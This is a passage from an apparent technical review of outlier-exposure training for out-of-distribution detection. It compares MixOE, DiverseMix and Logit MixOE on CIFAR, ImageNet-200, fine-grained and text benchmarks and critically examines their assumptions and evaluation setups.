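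MixOE's labels may explain why LogitGap helps. At λ = 0.6 with ten classes, the label gives one class 0.64 and each of the others 0.04. Suppose the network makes that prediction for an unusual ID image, but gives 0.64 and 0.36 to the two classes that an OOD image resembles. MSP cannot separate the images because both score 0.64. The gap between the top two logits is ln(0.64/0.04) = 2.8 for the ID image and ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.6 for the OOD image, so LogitGap ranks them correctly. Nobody has checked whether such pairs are common in MixOE networks.

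### Blending outliers with one another

A network trained with outlier exposure can overfit to the outliers it trains on. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (Yao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiverseMix, which tries to prevent this by blending pairs of outliers so that the network sees more kinds of unfamiliar image. DiverseMix doesn't blend the ID images, so they keep their one-hot labels.

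The word "provably" refers to a bound on the error of a detector h. With a probability of at least 1−δ,

test error of h ≤ training error + reducible error + shift error + R + √(ln(1/δ) / 2M) + c

where M is the number of training samples, R measures how complex the available detectors are, and c is a constant that depends on the best achievable error. The reducible error measures how far h is from an ideal detector for the training outliers, and good training should bring it close to zero. The shift error is the important term:

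shift error = the largest disagreement, on test inputs, between an ideal detector for all OOD inputs and any detector that is ideal for the training outliers

Many detectors may handle the training outliers perfectly and still differ on other inputs, so the upper bound must cover the worst of them. Adding new kinds of outlier rules out some of these detectors, and the worst of those left cannot be worse than before. Yao and colleagues conclude that adding blended outliers does not raise the upper bound.

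The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The auxiliary outliers, and the blends made from them, are all genuinely OOD.
- The network is flexible enough that one detector can be ideal for both the training outliers and all other OOD inputs.
- Training succeeds equally well with and without blending.
- A blend of outliers from two different classes, if it is not too lopsided, belongs to neither class.

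The proof also requires that the blend belong to no other class in the outlier set. Yao and colleagues say this is clear, but it doesn't follow from the assumption about the two original classes.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem compares upper bounds on the error, not the errors themselves. Suppose three detectors are all perfect on the training outliers and have test errors of 5%, 20% and 40%. The shift term must be large enough to cover the 40% error. If blending rules out the third detector, the worst case falls to 20%. But training without blending might happen to produce the 5% detector and training with blending the 20% one, in which case blending would raise the actual error while lowering the bound. The two bounds can also be equal, which could happen if the overlays that blending produces don't resemble anything in the test set. The theorem therefore gives a reason to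 try blending outliers, but only experiments can show whether it works.

### How DiverseMix chooses its blends

Ordinary Mixup draws λ without looking at the images. DiverseMix first computes the current detection score S of both outliers, with higher scores meaning more ID-like, and turns the two scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(Sᵢ/T) / [exp(Sᵢ/T) + exp(Sⱼ/T)]

λ ~ Beta(wᵢα, wⱼα)

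The average of λ is wᵢ, so the outlier that the detector more easily mistakes for in-distribution data tends to make up most of the blend. The temperature T controls how strongly the scores affect the weights. On CIFAR, Yao and colleagues used the energy score with α = 4 and T = 10. With these settings, two outliers with energy scores of 12 and 2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and λ is drawn from Beta(2.9, 1.1).

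With T = 1, the same two scores would give weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the blend would be almost identical to the first outlier. This explains why, in the tests of T, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 5.4% at T = 1, the same as with no blending, compared with 1.9% at T = 10.

They also compared DiverseMix with simpler ways of altering the outliers. The table gives average FPR95 over six OOD sets.

| Treatment of outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
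|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 16.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.7 | 19.9 |
| Mixup, α = 4 | 4.0 | 12.6 |
| DiverseMix | 1.9 | 8.5 |

Blending the outliers helps, and the score-based rule seems to help about as much again. But the comparison slightly favours DiverseMix. When two outliers have equal scores, DiverseMix draws λ from Beta(2, 2), while the Mixup version draws it from Beta(4, 4), which gives more even blends. Some of the gain might therefore come from gentler mixing and not from the use of scores. (CutMix gave no clear improvement, and its figures differ slightly between the main paper and the appendix.)

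### Benchmark results for DiverseMix

For CIFAR, Yao and colleagues trained a DenseNet with the energy-based loss and used downsampled ImageNet images as outliers. For ImageNet-200, they trained a ResNet-18 with the outlier exposure loss and used the other 800 ImageNet classes as outliers. The table includes POEM, a method that selects the most useful outliers instead of blending them. Yao and colleagues took some of the CIFAR baselines from the POEM paper.

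| Training | CIFAR-10, FPR95 / AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 / AUROC | ImageNet-200, AUROC near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (MSP) | 59.0 / 90.6 | 80.3 / 73.1 | 82.8 / 88.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 9.7 / 98.3 | 19.5 / 94.9 | 86.9 / 90.5 |
| MixOE | 14.5 / 97.2 | 27.7 / 92.9 | 83.4 / 90.6 |
| Energy loss with outliers | 4.6 / 98.9 | 19.3 / 96.7 | 86.0 / 89.7 |
| POEM | 2.5 / 99.4 | 15.1 / 97.8 | – |
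| DiverseMix | 1.9 / 99.4 | 8.5 / 98.2 | 86.4 / 91.4 |

The largest improvement is on CIFAR-100, where DiverseMix's FPR95 is 44% lower than POEM's, although its AUROC is higher by less than half a point. Blending outliers with one another adds little on ImageNet-200, where DiverseMix is half a point worse than outlier exposure on near-OOD images and 0.8 points better on far-OOD images. MixOE trails outlier exposure on CIFAR, as it did in OpenOOD, but matches it on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200.

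The CIFAR averages include resized LSUN, a test set on which DiverseMix made no errors for CIFAR-10 and almost none for CIFAR-100. The OpenOOD benchmark excludes this set because resizing left visible artefacts that make detection trivial. For CIFAR-100, DiverseMix's FPR95 on Places365, a collection of scenes, was 26.6%, three times its average.

### Blending logits

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moved MixOE's blending from the images to the logits. Their method, Logit MixOE, feeds the ID image and the outlier through the network separately and blends the two sets of logits:

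ṽ = λ · v(ID) + (1−λ) · v(outlier)

It then trains ṽ towards the same blended label as MixOE:

loss = CE(ID image, one-hot label) + η · CE(ṽ, blended label)

An additional consistency loss asks the network to respond linearly to blended images. It is the distance between the blended logits and the logits of the blended image:

consistency loss = ‖ṽ − v(x̃)‖₂

The table gives their results at α = 1, the setting they focus on. Each cell shows accuracy, AUROC and FPR95, all in percent.

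| Training | Birds | Aircraft | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 84.9 / 99.3 / 3.5 | 88.7 / 99.5 / 1.2 | 88.5 / 99.5 / 1.4 |
| MixOE with consistency | 79.6 / 99.8 / 0.4 | 89.2 / 99.9 / 0.5 | 87.6 / 99.4 / 1.6 |
| Logit MixOE without consistency | 82.8 / 97.6 / 12.8 | 85.8 / 98.5 / 5.9 | 89.1 / 99.2 / 3.5 |
| Logit MixOE with consistency | 81.5 / 99.8 / 0.8 | 89.2 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 87.6 / 99.5 / 1.0 |

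Without the consistency loss, blending logits performs worse than MixOE on all three datasets. With it, Logit MixOE's AUROC is about half a point higher than MixOE's on birds and aircraft but no higher on butterflies. Adding the same loss to MixOE gives almost the same AUROC, so the gain comes from the consistency loss, not from blending logits.

Blending only the logits may cause problems. Suppose the network has ten classes and gives outliers ten equal logits. To fit the blended label exactly, the ID image's top logit would have to exceed the others by 6.3 at λ = 0.2, by 4.8 at λ = 0.5 and by 4.6 at λ = 0.8. No single gap satisfies all three, while the loss on clean images always falls as the gap widens. Blending logits therefore directly restrains the logits of clean ID images, which ordinary MixOE affects only indirectly.

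The consistency loss can also reduce accuracy. Shinohara and colleagues found that it shrinks the logits in general and pushes those of outliers towards zero, and they suggest that the network may then lose some of the structure that separates the ID classes. On birds, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 79.6% when they added the loss to MixOE. With the loss, accuracy was lower when mixing was stronger, at 77.9% for α = 10 compared with 83.3% for α = 0.1.

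The absolute results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Shinohara and colleagues describe the OOD images as held-out classes, as in the original tests, but the linear version of MixOE reached an AUROC of only 78% to 81% on held-out birds in those tests, compared with 99% in the newer results. The newer accuracies may have been measured on validation data, because they match fractions of 800, 576 and 768 images. These are exactly the sizes of MixOE's first validation sets for birds, aircraft and butterflies without the last incomplete batch of 32, while the original test sets have thousands of images. If the OOD images also came from the validation data, they were WebVision pictures like the training outliers, which are much easier to detect than unfamiliar birds. The half-point gain is therefore weak evidence about fine-grained detection.

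### Which scores these methods train

Each of these methods shapes a particular part of the network's output, and its inventors mostly tested it with a score that uses that part.

| Method | What it blends | Training target | Score in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Nothing | Uniform label for outliers | MSP |
| MixOE | ID image with outlier | ID label blended with uniform label | MSP |
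| DiverseMix, CIFAR | Outlier with outlier | Energy score below a margin | Energy |
| DiverseMix, ImageNet-200 | Outlier with outlier | Uniform label | MSP |
| Logit MixOE | Logits of ID image and outlier | ID label blended with uniform label | Not named |

None of these tests uses KNN, the score that often held up best or even improved after ordinary mixing. It is unclear whether blending in outliers also improves the features or only the final layer's response to them. AugDelete could help answer this. If retraining the last layer on ID images alone erased most of the benefit, the outliers would mainly have changed that layer.

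### A test on text

Yao and colleagues also tried DiverseMix on text. They used sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of movie reviews labelled as positive or negative, as ID data and Wikipedia text from WikiText-2 as outliers. Sequences of words can't be meaningfully averaged, so they blended the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. They fine-tuned the same kind of network with either outlier exposure or DiverseMix and tested it on four other text collections.

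| OOD text | MSP, FPR95 / AUROC | Outlier exposure | DiverseMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 52.6 / 76.2 | 27.1 / 87.6 | 21.6 / 90.1 |
| Multi30K | 76.0 / 60.7 | 35.7 / 87.1 | 19.4 / 92.4 |
| WMT16 | 68.7 / 67.3 | 14.3 / 94.6 | 11.9 / 95.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 83.0 / 56.4 | 5.4 / 97.0 | 4.2 / 97.9 |
| Average | 70.1 / 65.1 | 20.6 / 91.6 | 14.3 / 94.0 |

DiverseMix beats outlier exposure on all four datasets, though most of the average gain in FPR95 comes from Multi30K. Average AUROC improves by 2.5 points, several times the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 0.7 points. Outlier exposure itself also has a large effect, consistent with earlier experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which it raised AUROC on the same movie reviews from 61.6% to 89.3%.

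This is reasonable evidence that blending outliers can work on data other than photographs, but it covers one small dataset. It also does not test Mixup on the ID data, since DiverseMix leaves the movie reviews unblended.

### Objections to auxiliary outliers

The most obvious objection to these methods is that they need outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that someone has to scrape, curate or download them. This is easy for everyday photographs, but a hospital or a factory may have no large collection of suitable images.

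The variety of the outliers matters more than their number. MixOE's fine-tuning used at most 70,000 outliers. Yao and colleagues reduced their outlier set to a tenth of its size while keeping all 1,000 classes, and detection on CIFAR-100 stayed fairly stable. When they also cut the number of classes to 100, detection became much worse with every method, although DiverseMix remained the best.

Artificial outliers were a poor substitute for real ones in early tests. Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, but the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. Images from a generative network worked better, though not as well as real and varied ones.

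A more serious objection is that the training outliers may overlap with the test sets. If they include classes that later serve as OOD test images, the detector has simply learned to recognise those classes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first version of OpenOOD had this flaw. They fixed it for CIFAR by removing 203 classes from the outliers. They don't test methods that train on outliers on ImageNet-1K, because it is hard to find suitable outliers that don't overlap with the test sets.

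Outliers can come from the same source as the test images even after shared classes are removed. Zhang and colleagues found that outliers help mainly when the test images resemble them, and this effect can be large. In the LogitGap experiments on CIFAR-10, switching from plain training to outlier exposure lowered FPR95 from 43.3% to 2.5% on Tiny ImageNet, but only from 53.1% to 35.8% on CIFAR-100. If the outliers came from ImageNet, as they do in OpenOOD, they shared a source with Tiny ImageNet. Similarity can't fully explain the improvement, however, because FPR95 also fell from 25.8% to 1.1% on SVHN, whose images of house numbers look nothing like ImageNet.

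MixOE is less open to the objection because Zhang and colleagues removed everything related to the test subjects from the outliers. However, their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft. All the methods started from the same pretrained weights, so the pretraining doesn't explain the differences between them.

Outliers can also contain ID classes. Some of the ImageNet classes that Yao and colleagues used as outliers also appear in CIFAR, so the network may have to classify one dog confidently and be unsure about another. They cropped each 64-pixel image to 32 pixels and argue that the object is unlikely to remain in the crop. That seems optimistic, because objects often fill much of an ImageNet picture. But accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100, so the overlap did little visible harm to classification.

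Blending training images with outliers raised accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others. On the four fine-grained datasets, MixOE raised accuracy by about one point on average, while outlier exposure lowered it by 0.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blends close to the ID images act as extra training data, which matters when each class has only a few dozen images. In OpenOOD, MixOE lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 2.1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on ImageNet-200. Yao and colleagues retested MixOE and found gains of 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on ImageNet-200. Their experiments and OpenOOD's used different outliers for CIFAR but drew them from the same 800 classes for ImageNet-200, so the choice of outliers can't explain all of the disagreement.
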